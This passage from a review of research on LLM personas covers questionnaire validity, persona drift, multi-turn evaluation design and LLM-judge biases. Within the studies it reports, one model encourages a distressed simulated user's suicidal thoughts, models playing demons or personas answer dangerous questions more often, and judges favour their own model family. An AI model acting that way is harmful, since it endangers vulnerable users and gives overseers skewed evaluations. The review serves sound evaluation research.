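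People's ratings of the chatbot's personality also predicted how much they liked using it, with correlations as high as 0.76, compared with at most 0.19 for the chatbot's self-ratings. Some of that advantage is probably artificial, because the same person rated both the personality and the experience after one conversation, and an enjoyable chat could have raised both ratings.

### Items that reveal what they test

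In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025, since revised), Song, Choi and colleagues offer an explanation for why questionnaire scores look so orderly. They gave eight open models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, questionnaires about the Big Five and ten basic values, such as benevolence and power. They then compared the results with the probability each model assigned to various replies to real user queries.

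The 104 queries came from chatbot logs, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, and each had five candidate replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking. A reply counts as agreeable if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with the raters' agreeableness. This avoids asking an LLM judge to decide which replies sound agreeable. The model's score for a trait or value $c$ is

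$$L_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{m_q}\sum_{j=1}^{m_q} \log P(y_{qj} \mid q)\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of queries with at least one reply linked to $c$, $m_q$ is how many such replies query $q$ has, and $P(y_{qj} \mid q)$ is the probability that the model would answer query $q$ with the $j$-th of them. In other words, the score is the average log-probability of the replies that people high in $c$ identify with. Song and colleagues used the scores to rank each model's traits and values, and checked whether the questionnaires gave the same ranking.

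Two questionnaires on the same subject gave similar rankings, with average correlations of 0.74 for values and 0.77 for the Big Five. The average correlations between questionnaires and replies were only 0.11 to 0.31. Rankings of just five traits are unstable, so the figures for single models mean little. For example, the largest Qwen model's replies correlated at 0.90 with one Big Five questionnaire and 0.05 with the other. But the gap between the averages was significant for both values and traits, and it remained when Song and colleagues adjusted for reply length.

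The two methods might measure different things, but in people they are related. People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they would identify with, even for participants whose data had not been used to link replies to traits. If a model's questionnaire answers worked as a person's do, they should have predicted its replies at least a little better than they did.

Song and colleagues think the wording of the items is largely responsible. In a Big Five item such as "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature", the word "forgiving" gives away the trait, so a model can recognise that the item is about agreeableness and give the answer that suits a pleasant assistant. If it does the same with every agreeableness item, its answers will be consistent even if it has no stable tendency to behave agreeably. The reply test includes an agreeableness item without such a clue, about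 whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend.

The models could tell what the questionnaires tested. When asked whether an item measured a given trait or value, they had average F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.83 on the four questionnaires, but 0.09 on the replies. F1 is an accuracy score that counts both misses and false alarms, with a maximum of 1. The answers showed the same difference. In the longer Big Five questionnaire, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in item scores, compared with about 9% expected by chance. In the replies, it explained no more than a random grouping would.

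A better test of this explanation is to change the wording. Song and colleagues rewrote 84 items to make their subject less obvious, so that "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The share of variation that traits explained fell from 49% to 24%. For values, it fell only from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance. Some of the change may have occurred because the new items are also narrower, since a talkative person need not talk longer than everyone else. But the rewritten questionnaires matched the replies better than the originals did, which narrower items alone would not obviously explain.

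Training models to follow instructions seems to strengthen the effect. Song and colleagues compared four base models with their instruction-trained versions. The share of variation explained by the values rose from 42% to 61% on the original value items but stayed at 45% on the rewritten ones. Four pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but all four showed the same trend.

### Personas that move only the answers

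The same recognition could make a persona look more effective than it is. If a prompt describes an 80-year-old and an item mentions tradition, a model can easily work out the expected answer, but a query about a cinema outing contains far fewer clues to it.

Song and colleagues tested this with eight demographic personas in seven of their models. They compared how each persona shifted a model's values with the differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey. A similarity of 1 means the model's values moved in the same direction as the human difference, and −1 means they moved in the opposite direction.

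| Persona | Questionnaire (40 items) | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.60 | −0.03 |

The personas did shift the probabilities of the replies, but not in the way people's answers differ. Song and colleagues call the shifts incoherent, but the table also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the replies may have responded more to the presence of a persona than to its content. Men's and women's values differ from the overall average in opposite directions. If a model's replies shifted the same way for both personas, the similarity to the survey would be positive for one and negative for the other, and about the same size. The table shows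 roughly this pattern for sex, politics and education. A tester could check this explanation by comparing the two shifts with each other instead of with the survey.

The questionnaire shifts, by contrast, were exaggerated. Relative to the spread of values in each profile, they were more than three times the size of the human differences. A benchmark that rewarded large shifts would therefore have favoured an exaggerated persona.

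This experiment covered only demographic personas and values, because the European survey has no Big Five items. *The Personality Illusion* reports a test of personality personas on twelve instruction-tuned models, ten of them open. One persona was agreeable, which might make a model more sycophantic, and the other had strong self-control, which might make it take fewer risks in a card game. The researchers then tried to infer from a model's scores whether it had received the persona. When self-reported agreeableness rose by one standard deviation, the odds that the model had the agreeable persona rose about fiftyfold. The same rise in sycophancy increased the odds by about 3%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Of the three ways of writing the persona, one had a small but significant effect on sycophancy, and none had a significant effect on risk-taking.

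These results show that a designer can't use an agreeableness score to predict sycophancy. They are weaker evidence that the persona had no effect on behaviour, because a kind character can still hold firm on a moral dilemma.

The split between answers and text can also appear when a researcher steers the model without a prompt. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, edited the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B (Balcells works at Plastic Labs). They had the model answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano, and explain each answer. They then gave it those explanations as character descriptions, had it respond to ordinary requests, and recorded its activations. Linear regression found the direction in the activations that best predicted each trait score. To steer the model, they added some of that direction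 to an activation $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$$

Here $r$ is the direction for the trait and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Above about 0.4 in either direction, the output turned to gibberish.

The model then had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As $\alpha$ increased, its choices moved from introverted to extraverted, but the steering no longer affected them when the prompt also described an extravert. On open-ended requests, such as describing a hard decision or answering an unhappy customer, the steering seemed to change very little.

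Frising and Balcells inspected the open text without scoring it, so they could have missed small changes. They suggest that personality may show subtly in such scenarios, or that the scenario overrides the steering. The cause could also be that they edited the activations only at the last word of the prompt, which may be enough to change a choice between statements but could lose its influence over a long reply. The result is a good reason not to validate steering with forced-choice questions alone, but it doesn't show that steering can't change open text.

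### Tasks that leave no room for a trait

A request for music recommendations rarely calls for political views. If a model with a left-wing persona answers only about jazz, a tester can't tell from that answer whether the persona works.

Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, show how much this matters. They gave five open models personas based on happiness, occupation, personality or politics, and compared surveys, 800-word personal stories, social media posts, answers to single questions and short chats. GPT-4o judged which characteristics each text expressed. They measured inconsistency as

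$$H = -\frac{\sum_{x \in X} P(x)\log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

where $X$ is the set of possible labels, such as introverted and extraverted, and $P(x)$ is the share of texts with label $x$. A persona that always comes across as introverted scores 0, and one that comes across each way half the time scores 1.

The models were most consistent in surveys, stories and social media posts. They were less consistent when answering single questions and in chats, where they expressed assigned characteristics no more consistently than unassigned ones. Stories and posts are also open text, so the freedom to write at length doesn't explain the difference. The models were asked for something personal in the stories and for updates that reflect the character in the posts, whereas several chat questions were about television or music.

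The measure also makes neutral replies look inconsistent, because Reusens and colleagues count a neutral text as a random choice between the labels. If an introverted persona sounds introverted in half its replies and neutral in the rest, about 75% of the labels will be "introverted" and 25% "extraverted". This gives an inconsistency score of 0.81, close to the maximum, even though the model never sounded extraverted. Reporting neutral texts separately would distinguish a model that contradicts its persona from one that had no occasion to show the trait.

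*Stories of Your Life as Others* (2026) provides the best evidence that a persona can affect open-ended text when the task allows it. Models wrote life stories from detailed psychometric profiles of real people. Personality was detectable in the stories across ten writing models and three scoring models, and nine of ten features of the stories' content correlated with the same features in the real participants' conversations. However, a life story is about as favourable a task as a tester could choose, and a detailed profile gives the model far more information than the five adjectives in Zou and colleagues' prompts.

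Generated text also follows a persona well when the persona's description specifies what the text should contain. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, asked seven models, all now outdated, to write statements that a particular person would agree with. One such person was a political liberal who supports a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. GPT-4 judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion, and its judgements closely matched those of human raters.

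Of the statements, 92.5% supported the opinion when it was typical of the person's political group, compared with 75.9% when it was untypical, as with a conservative who supports a path to citizenship. In the untypical cases, the models sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion instead. Such combinations are common, since 44.5% of self-described liberals and conservatives in the survey behind the personas held at least one of the ten beliefs most associated with the other side. Similarly, a model might well write the reserved woman who loves karaoke as someone who avoids it.

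Liu and colleagues also tested whether multiple-choice answers could predict which opinions a model would be easier to steer towards. The model's preferred answer matched the easier opinion 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance, and its answer probabilities explained only 1.8% of the variation in steering success. The link was weak partly because GPT-3.5 supported typical political opinions practically 100% of the time, which left almost no variation to predict. The test also used the models' default answers, so it doesn't show whether a persona that changes a model's answers would also change its text.

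### Raters, fixed replies and small models

Some tasks leave little room to express a trait, which may explain part of what Zou and colleagues found. An interviewer who mostly asks questions has few chances to seem outgoing. This would make the result reflect less badly on the chatbots, but the questionnaires would still be misleading. A designer who relied on the self-rating of 4.86 would wrongly expect applicants to find the interviewer outgoing.

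Weak human raters are a less convincing explanation. Each chatbot had only one rater, and random errors lower correlations, but they don't change the expected difference between the average ratings of the high and low versions. Careless raters would shrink that difference for every trait. For agreeableness, people's ratings showed 72% of the difference in the self-ratings. If carelessness affected all the traits equally, it could explain a loss of at most 28%, but the other four traits lost between 74% and 87%. Some traits may be harder to judge from a short chat, but designers of chatbots that people use only briefly need to know that too.

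Fixed replies are a more serious problem for Song and colleagues, because a persona might change what a model writes without changing the probabilities of five replies that somebody else wrote. To check that the replies were realistic, the researchers mixed the five candidates for each query with ten that the model wrote itself and ranked all 15 by probability. The most probable candidate had a median rank of 4. This is fairly reassuring, since the top candidate would rank between second and third on average if the candidates were just like the model's own replies. But the check covers only the top candidate, and the score also uses the other four. The finding that questionnaires disagree with reply probabilities is solid, but the claim that demographic personas fail to show up in behaviour needs a test with freely written text.

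Larger models might also show more human-like links between self-reports and behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, before the researchers added personas, these links ran in the direction known from people 82% of the time for the largest Qwen model, compared with 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. Chance would give 50%. But small size can't explain the result from 500 chatbots, because that experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model at the time. Newer models may stay in character better, and repeating that experiment with one of them would be the most useful check.

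Such a repeat could borrow from *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), in which a model playing a patient describes three typical situations from the patient's life and then fills in three clinical questionnaires. Observer models fill in the same questionnaires from the transcript, without seeing the persona or the diagnosis. Using the same items makes the two sets of scores easier to compare, and hiding the persona stops the observers from repeating it. However, the patient model fills in the questionnaires in the same conversation as its descriptions, so a designer who copies the method should separate the questionnaires from the descriptions.

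## How a multi-turn evaluation works and what it can detect

To find out whether a persona shows outside a questionnaire, a tester has to talk with the model and score the conversation. A multi-turn evaluation does this hundreds of times. Its designer chooses the scenario, who plays the user, the number of turns, what to rate, and how to combine the ratings. Each choice limits what the test can detect. Some designers run long conversations but score them one message at a time, which loses most of the information a long conversation could provide.

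### From opening message to score

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that shows all five choices clearly. It measures how often chatbots behave as if they were human, using 14 behaviours such as expressing empathy, claiming a childhood or referring to a friendship with the user. These aren't Big Five traits, but a tester could use the same steps to measure warmth or reserve.

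The researchers began with 120 casual questions, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote each one to fit eight scenarios, two each from friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. This produced 960 opening messages. In the burnout scenario, for example, the user complains of feeling drained and then asks about the chatbot's childhood. The human-like behaviours were most frequent in friendship and life coaching, so a test that used only trip planning would have found fewer.

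The user can be a person, a fixed script or a simulated user. People react naturally, as in the 500 conversations that Zou and colleagues collected, but nobody can have the same conversation with two different models. A fixed script sends every model the same messages but can't respond to what the model writes. A simulated user can respond and is cheaper than a person, but it makes errors. Ibrahim and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro again and told it to play a human with a particular goal, keep its messages brief, stay on the subject and avoid flattery. They repeated part of the test with two other models as the user, and with a user who wanted emotional support or was sceptical. The frequency of individual behaviours changed, but the ranking of the four behaviour categories stayed the same.

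Each conversation lasted five turns, which gave 4,800 messages for each of the four models tested, all from 2024. Three LLM judges then labelled every message for 13 of the 14 behaviours, and a count of pronouns covered the other. Each judge answered yes or no three times per behaviour, and the researchers kept its most common answer. They counted a behaviour as present if at least two judges found it. This produced 561,600 yes-or-no answers per model, all from judges reading the model's text rather than from the model describing itself.

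The resulting profile shows how often each behaviour appeared. The four models had similar profiles, and their most frequent behaviours were relationship-building, such as validating the user's feelings, and using first-person pronouns.

Messages from the same conversation resemble each other, so the design effect applies here too. If the correlation between two labels from one conversation is 0.3, the 4,800 messages carry about as much information as 2,200 independent ones. The true figure is probably lower, since all 960 conversations came from the same 120 questions.

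### Behaviours that appear after the first reply

For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came in turns two to five. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as evidence that multi-turn testing is necessary. A test of opening replies alone would have missed many conversations in which these behaviours occurred.

However, the figure doesn't show that the behaviours build up as a conversation goes on. Suppose a behaviour has a steady 10% chance of appearing in any reply. It will appear at least once in $1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$ of five-turn conversations, but in the first reply in only 10% of them. About three-quarters of its first appearances will therefore come after the first reply, even though its chance of appearing never changes. More than half will come after the first reply for any behaviour with a steady chance below about 48%. Only two of the 14 behaviours appeared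 in more than half of the messages of all four models, so steady rates could easily produce the nine. A tester who sent five unrelated messages in five new conversations might have found just as many.

A second analysis comes closer to showing that the sequence matters. When a reply contained one of the behaviours, the next reply was more likely to contain one too, especially for rarer ones such as claims to have a body. The earlier reply may have set a pattern for the model to continue. But some conversations invite such claims throughout. For example, a user who asks about the model's childhood will probably follow up on the answer. To separate the two explanations, a tester could remove the claim from the earlier reply, send the same next message and see whether the model still makes such a claim in its next reply.

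### Checking the ratings against people

Ibrahim and colleagues checked the judges by having 37 people label 924 exchanges, with three people labelling each one. The judges' labels generally matched people's labels about as often as people's labels matched each other. This is weak evidence of accuracy for behaviours on which people often disagreed. People gave the same answer about a claimed personal history 87% of the time, but about empathy only 56% of the time. The judges' combined labels had a weighted precision (roughly, the share that matched the human majority) above 0.85 for eight of the 13 behaviours, and 0.64 for empathy. Relationship-building, the most prominent part of the profiles, therefore depends partly on the behaviour that was hardest for both people and judges to identify.

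The researchers also tested whether the labelled behaviours affect users. In their experiment, 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompted to show the behaviours often and the other to avoid them. People rated the first version 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. They were also more likely to treat the first as a person in written descriptions. This is good evidence that the pipeline measures something users notice. It doesn't show that they would notice the much smaller differences between the four ordinary models, because the prompts, one of which told the model that it was sentient and had a body, made the two versions as different as possible.

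### What only a sequence can show

Ibrahim and colleagues showed each judge a single user message and the reply to it. A judge could therefore detect a model's claim to have grown up by the sea, but would also need to see the reply from two turns earlier to notice that it contradicted a claim to have grown up in the mountains.

Suppose a model plays the reserved woman who loves karaoke, and a colleague asks about her weekend. She says she'll mostly stay in, apart from karaoke on Saturday with two friends. He asks to bring six people from the office, and she says she'd rather keep it small. He tells her she's being unfriendly, and she replies, "All right, bring them. I'll sit at the back." He then asks how to sum a spreadsheet column, and she gives him the formula in one line. Finally, he asks what she's going to sing on Saturday, and she says she doesn't sing in front of people.

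These replies fail as a sequence, although a judge who rated them one at a time for reserve would probably pass them all and might give the last one the highest mark. The woman has forgotten the plan she described at the start and now acts like a stereotype of a reserved person. She also gave way as soon as her colleague complained, although he offered no new reason. Whether that is out of character depends on her description, since some reserved people do give in to avoid a scene. The tester could check by having the colleague push again in another conversation, once with a good reason and once without.

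The question about the spreadsheet also tests whether the persona survives a change of subject. If the woman had remembered her plans before the question but not after it, the change of subject would be a likely cause. A tester can measure recovery by scoring the persona before an interruption, during it and after the conversation returns to the old subject. Averaging the scores over all the turns would hide changes during the conversation. Scores of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1 have the same average as scores of 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, but the persona weakens in the first case and strengthens in the second.

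Whether an evaluation detects differences between models can also depend on what the tester rates. *Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in 3,400 conversations, with separate models playing the user and judging the results. The best open and closed models were statistically indistinguishable on subjective ratings, but differed by a factor of up to nine on an objective measure of how well they tracked what the user wanted as the conversation developed.

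### Persona drift over a hundred rounds

Persona drift is the loss or change of an assigned persona as a conversation goes on. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a hypothesis that drift happens because the instruction setting up the persona loses influence as the conversation grows.

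One way to measure drift is to ask the same questions at intervals. *SPASM* (2026) uses questions about the persona's values and how it copes with stress. Repeating the questions makes the answers easy to compare, but they are still self-descriptions, which can stay in character while behaviour changes. The questions might also reinforce the persona. A tester can avoid this by asking them in a copy of the conversation and continuing the original without them.

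Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, used such copies on a large scale. They gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the office manager Michael Scott and the computer HAL 9000, and ran conversations of just over 100 rounds with each. The user's messages followed a fixed list. In one type of conversation they were interview questions, such as a request to name a favourite book. In the other they were requests that real people had sent to chatbots, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each finished conversation at ten points and placed the resulting pieces before questions from ordinary tests. The score after $k$ rounds is

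$$M(k) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f(p, h_k, x)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of test questions, $p$ is the persona, $h_k$ is the first $k$ rounds of conversation, $f$ gives the model's reply to question $x$, and $s$ scores that reply. The difference between $M(0)$ and $M(k)$ shows how much the conversation changed the result. One saved conversation can serve hundreds of test questions, and no question affects the answer to another.

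The researchers also ran the whole evaluation without a persona, so that they could tell a return to the default character from a general decline. If a model with a persona scores 0.9 for fidelity at first and 0.6 later, while the same model without a persona stays at 0.3, the persona version has moved halfway back to the default.

The models moved back towards their defaults. Ratings of their knowledge of the character, their style and their ability to stay in character all fell. In conversations made up of ordinary requests, the decline was significant by about round seven and the models never recovered, while in interviews it became significant only in the last rounds. The early decline matters more in practice, because 99.99% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat, a large dataset, are shorter than 100 rounds. The models' Big Five profiles, which an LLM judge rated from their answers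 to open questions, also moved away from the characters' reference profiles and towards those of the models without personas. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues conclude that ordinary requests weaken a persona faster than interviews do. Some of the difference may come from the requests themselves, since HAL 9000 has less opportunity to sound like HAL in a shortbread recipe than in an answer about his childhood. When the researchers asked the same test questions after both types of conversation, the difference mostly disappeared. Answers to questions about the character were about equally good. The Big Five profiles were usually about equally far from the reference, but those after ordinary requests were closer to the model's default. The ordinary requests also included "Who made you?" and "What can you do?", which invite the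 model to answer as an AI. Once it does, that answer stays in the conversation for it to imitate.

At the start of the conversation, models with personas were worse at following general instructions than models without them, and the gap closed as the personas faded. This result depends on an LLM judge whose choices barely agreed with a human's beyond chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.12, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In a stricter test, scored by a program that checked exact requirements, models with personas were also less accurate overall, but most of the changes over the conversation were not significant.

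At first, the personas also made models answer dangerous questions more often than the default models did, and refuse harmless ones more often. As the conversations grew longer, the models with personas refused more of the dangerous questions, until they were about as safe as the default models. This change is an improvement in safety but a failure to maintain the persona. Refusals of harmless questions rose after interviews but fell after ordinary requests. Some of these refusals may come from the persona rather than from excessive caution. After 102 rounds as Juno, a sarcastic teenager from a film, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to give Minnie Mouse's address because it wasn't some Disney character's personal assistant, which counts as a refusal but is in character for Juno.

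### Conversations in which models leave their default character

A model without an assigned persona starts as the default Assistant and can drift from it too. Lu and colleagues measured this drift using the model's internal activations rather than judges' ratings. They took a model's average activations when it answered normally, subtracted its average when it played other roles, and used the resulting direction to score how Assistant-like each reply was. Three other models took turns playing the user, in 100 conversations for each of four areas. The drift in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, described earlier, appeared with all three simulated users, so one simulated user's habits can't explain it.

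The researchers then grouped the user messages that came before the most and least Assistant-like replies:

| Messages that kept the model close to the Assistant | Messages that moved it away |
|---|---|
| Requests for a limited task, such as a checklist | Pressure to reflect on its own nature |
| Technical questions | Demands to describe what it experiences |
| Requests to edit or refine a text | Requests to write in a particular voice |
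| Practical how-to questions | Emotional disclosures from a vulnerable user |

The content of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in how Assistant-like the next reply was, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Much of what looks like gradual drift may therefore be the model responding to a user whose messages have become more personal. If so, conversation length matters mainly because people don't usually start with their most painful disclosure. A tester can check this by sending a message from late in the conversation as the first message of a new one. If the model moves just as far from its default character, the earlier turns weren't needed to produce the shift.

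Leaving the Assistant persona isn't harmful in itself. An angel and a demon are about equally far from it, but Lu and colleagues got more harmful answers from models playing demons. Across all the roles they tried, the distance from the Assistant in one reply correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers in the next. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Preventing the activations from moving too far from the Assistant cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without reducing scores on tests of ability. This is good evidence that the scale measures something that affects behaviour, although testers can use it only on models whose activations they can access.

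The steadiness in coding may not last through sessions longer than the 15 turns Lu and colleagues tested. *ContextEcho* (2026) followed 23 models through long sessions as coding agents and found substantial drift in some of them. In a closer look at when drift began, some models drifted almost at once, others took tens of steps, and one hardly changed. Summarizing the earlier conversation to save space, as coding tools often do, did not reliably restore the Assistant's usual manner. Inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens just before the next question moved all of the models back towards it. An evaluation that measures only drift would miss how easily some of it can be reversed.

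### Whether the number of turns matters in itself

To separate the effect of earlier turns from that of the latest message, the tester has to keep the latest message the same. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) did this for the general quality of replies in *TURNWISE*. They took requests from an existing single-turn test and added requests on related subjects before each one, for up to eight user messages in total. Each final request made sense without the earlier ones. GPT-4 wrote the earlier replies, so every model continued from the same conversation.

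An LLM judge then compared the model's final reply with a single-turn reply, meaning a reply to the same request without the earlier conversation. In the first two columns below, the single-turn reply is always GPT-4's. In the last column, it is the model's own, so a score below 50% means that the model did worse when the request came after a conversation.

| Model | Single-turn, against GPT-4 | Multi-turn, against GPT-4 | Multi-turn, against its own single-turn reply |
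|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5% | 83.5% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0% | 68.2% | 41.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1% | 52.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7% | 48.9% | 53.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 18.7% | 40.2% |

For nine of the ten models in the study, the multi-turn replies were judged worse than the same model's single-turn replies. The win rate against GPT-4 also fell as the number of turns increased. Since the final request was the same in both settings, the earlier turns must have changed the replies.

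The size of the loss is less certain. With the conversation included, GPT-5 Nano and Llama 3.1 8B clearly lost to their own single-turn replies but did slightly better against GPT-4 than they did without it. Only the comparison with GPT-4 corrects for reply length, so part of the loss may come from models writing less once a conversation is under way. Shorter replies could be sensible, because a person doesn't need the same background explained twice.

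Training can also reduce the loss. Training an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 artificial multi-turn conversations raised its score against its own single-turn replies from 30.1% to 42.9%. Graf and colleagues measured the quality of replies, but their design would also suit a persona test. The tester would send the model playing the reserved woman the same invitation twice, once as an opening message and once after seven turns about other things, and compare how reserved the two replies sound.

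### Adapting to the person

Holding a persona and adapting to a user are different goals, so the same conversation can fail a test of one and pass a test of the other. For example, a model playing a reserved woman might talk with someone who uses three exclamation marks per sentence. If the model is using them too by turn ten, it has adapted to the user but lost its persona.

Models do make such adjustments. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) compared models' replies with randomly chosen ones and found that the models matched the other speaker's style, often at least as much as people do. Models trained to follow instructions generally did so less than models without that training. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026), a study of real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, found that users also moved towards the model's style, though less than it moved towards theirs.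 A tester who sees the two becoming more alike should therefore check which of them changed. Matching someone's style is also a weak form of adaptation, because a model can copy a nervous customer's short sentences without working out what would reassure her.

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), a simulated user with a strong Big Five trait asks for recommendations and decides whether to book. The assistant receives either no information about the user's personality, an instruction to adapt to whatever the conversation reveals, or the trait and its description. Comparing the first two conditions shows the effect of the instruction, and comparing the last two shows how much being told the trait adds. The researchers don't claim that the assistant works out the trait. It may only be responding to signs such as hesitation or hostility, which a simulated user playing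 a single trait is likely to show more plainly than most customers would.

People also change their minds, which a fixed trait doesn't capture. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) presents a benchmark of 2,939 simulated conversations, each planned to run over 10 to 14 sessions, in which a user's preference can be established, uncertain or revised. A good assistant should act on an established preference and stop when the user revises it. Every turn comes with two acceptable replies and two that fail in realistic ways, such as relying on an outdated preference or asking too many questions. Supplying the replies makes scoring easier. But if a tester only asks a model to choose among them, the test has some of the weakness of an agree/disagree test, because recognizing a suitable reply is easier than writing one.

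Results from *PersonaFactory* (2026) suggest that giving a model a description of the user makes its replies suit that user better, while giving it a persona of its own adds little. A judge read a short description of the user and chose which of two replies suited that user better. Replies from a model with both a description of the user and a persona beat the default model's by 61 to 39, and beat those from a model with only a persona by 58 to 41. They effectively tied, at 49 to 51, with replies from a model that had only the description of the user. The persona did make the assistant's style easy to recognize.

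The same researchers also rewrote 300 requests in the voices of 12 users, who varied in things like message length, typos and attitude to AI. Because the request stays the same, any consistent difference between the replies must come from the user's voice. A multi-turn version could give two users the same problem and then swap their final replies. If a judge who knows both users can't tell that the replies were swapped, the model hasn't adapted to either of them.

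## What makes conversation scores unreliable and expensive

Every conversation score depends on a judge, and usually on a simulated user, as well as on the model being tested. The judge and the simulated user can both make mistakes that running more conversations won't remove. For example, if a tester swaps the model's replies to two users and the judge can't tell, the model may have failed to adapt to each user, or the judge may have missed the differences.

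### What LLM judges respond to besides the trait

LLM judges tend to favour longer replies, and people may too. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), simple predictors based only on surface features reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets. They matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test.

In a personality test, the length of a reply can be part of the trait. A talkative persona should write more, so a tester who adjusts every score for length removes some of the signal of extraversion along with any length bias. A safer check is to pad a reply with sentences that reveal nothing about the character and see whether its score changes.

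Judges may also prefer text like their own. This is hard to test, because a model that writes well deserves a high score even from itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having models judge selections of story elements instead of prose. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 elements from a list of 200. The same models rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points above the rest, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. The average preference for a judge's own selections fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that hardly varied their scores.

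But the average can be near zero even when judges have opposite biases. With all ten judges included, the preference still varied, with a spread between judges of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the quality they were rating. The selections also contained no text by the models, so the experiment can't show whether judges like their own style.

Conversational evaluations do show some favouritism. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how models handle a user's emotions, used two simulators from different companies, and each gave a higher score to its own model. With those models removed, the two simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93. Judges can also be more lenient towards one model family than another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge scored work produced with GPT models 0.33 points above human raters, and work produced with Claude models 0.16 points above them. A tester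 can keep a model from judging its own family, but needs human ratings to find out whether a judge is more lenient towards some families than others.

### Rating the label instead of the conduct

Chae and colleagues also showed judges selections with a note naming the model that had supposedly made them. A selection scored about 0.4 points higher when the note named the judge than when it named another model, whether or not the note was true. A persona description might have a similar effect. A judge that has just read "extremely reserved" may rate a neutral reply as reserved.

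Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, tested whether judges rely on the persona label alone. They had judges score the same reply against the persona it was written for and against the opposite persona, such as high and low agreeableness. A judge that looked only at the label could not tell which persona fitted the reply. GPT-5.4 gave the right persona the higher score in 97% of cases, and its other published score implies that the remaining 3% were ties.

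Closer personas were much harder for the judges. When the alternatives involved a different trait, such as extraversion in place of agreeableness, GPT-5.4 rated the right match above both alternatives 45–47% of the time, and Gemini 3 Flash 41%. Guessing would give 33%. These figures understate the judges' accuracy, because the judges rated on a five-point scale and a tie for first place counted as a failure. With half credit for ties, GPT-5.4 scored 79%. Some of the mistakes may also be reasonable, since an outgoing reply can be agreeable too.

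Li and colleagues propose replacing the single rating with narrower questions about what the reply is trying to do, how it treats the other person and how it is worded. For each question $d$, the judge assigns probabilities to three labels: the reply fits the persona, is unclear or goes against it. The score is

$$S = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=1}^{3} q_d(\text{fits})$$

where $q_d(\text{fits})$ is the probability of the first label. On the closer personas, this raised a Llama 3.1 judge from 58% to 76%, with half credit for ties. A Qwen 2.5 judge reached 81%, slightly above GPT-5.4's ordinary ratings. The improvement for weaker judges is real, but the method needs probabilities that companies often don't reveal.

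### Recognizing who is speaking

*PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a judge can't assess how well a character is played if it can't recognize the character. The test used exchanges from English novels, Chinese screenplays and videos in which experts explain a subject to people at different levels. The judge read a line from a known speaker and the reply to it, then picked the replier from four or five similar candidates with detailed profiles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, while twenty human volunteers averaged 90.8%.

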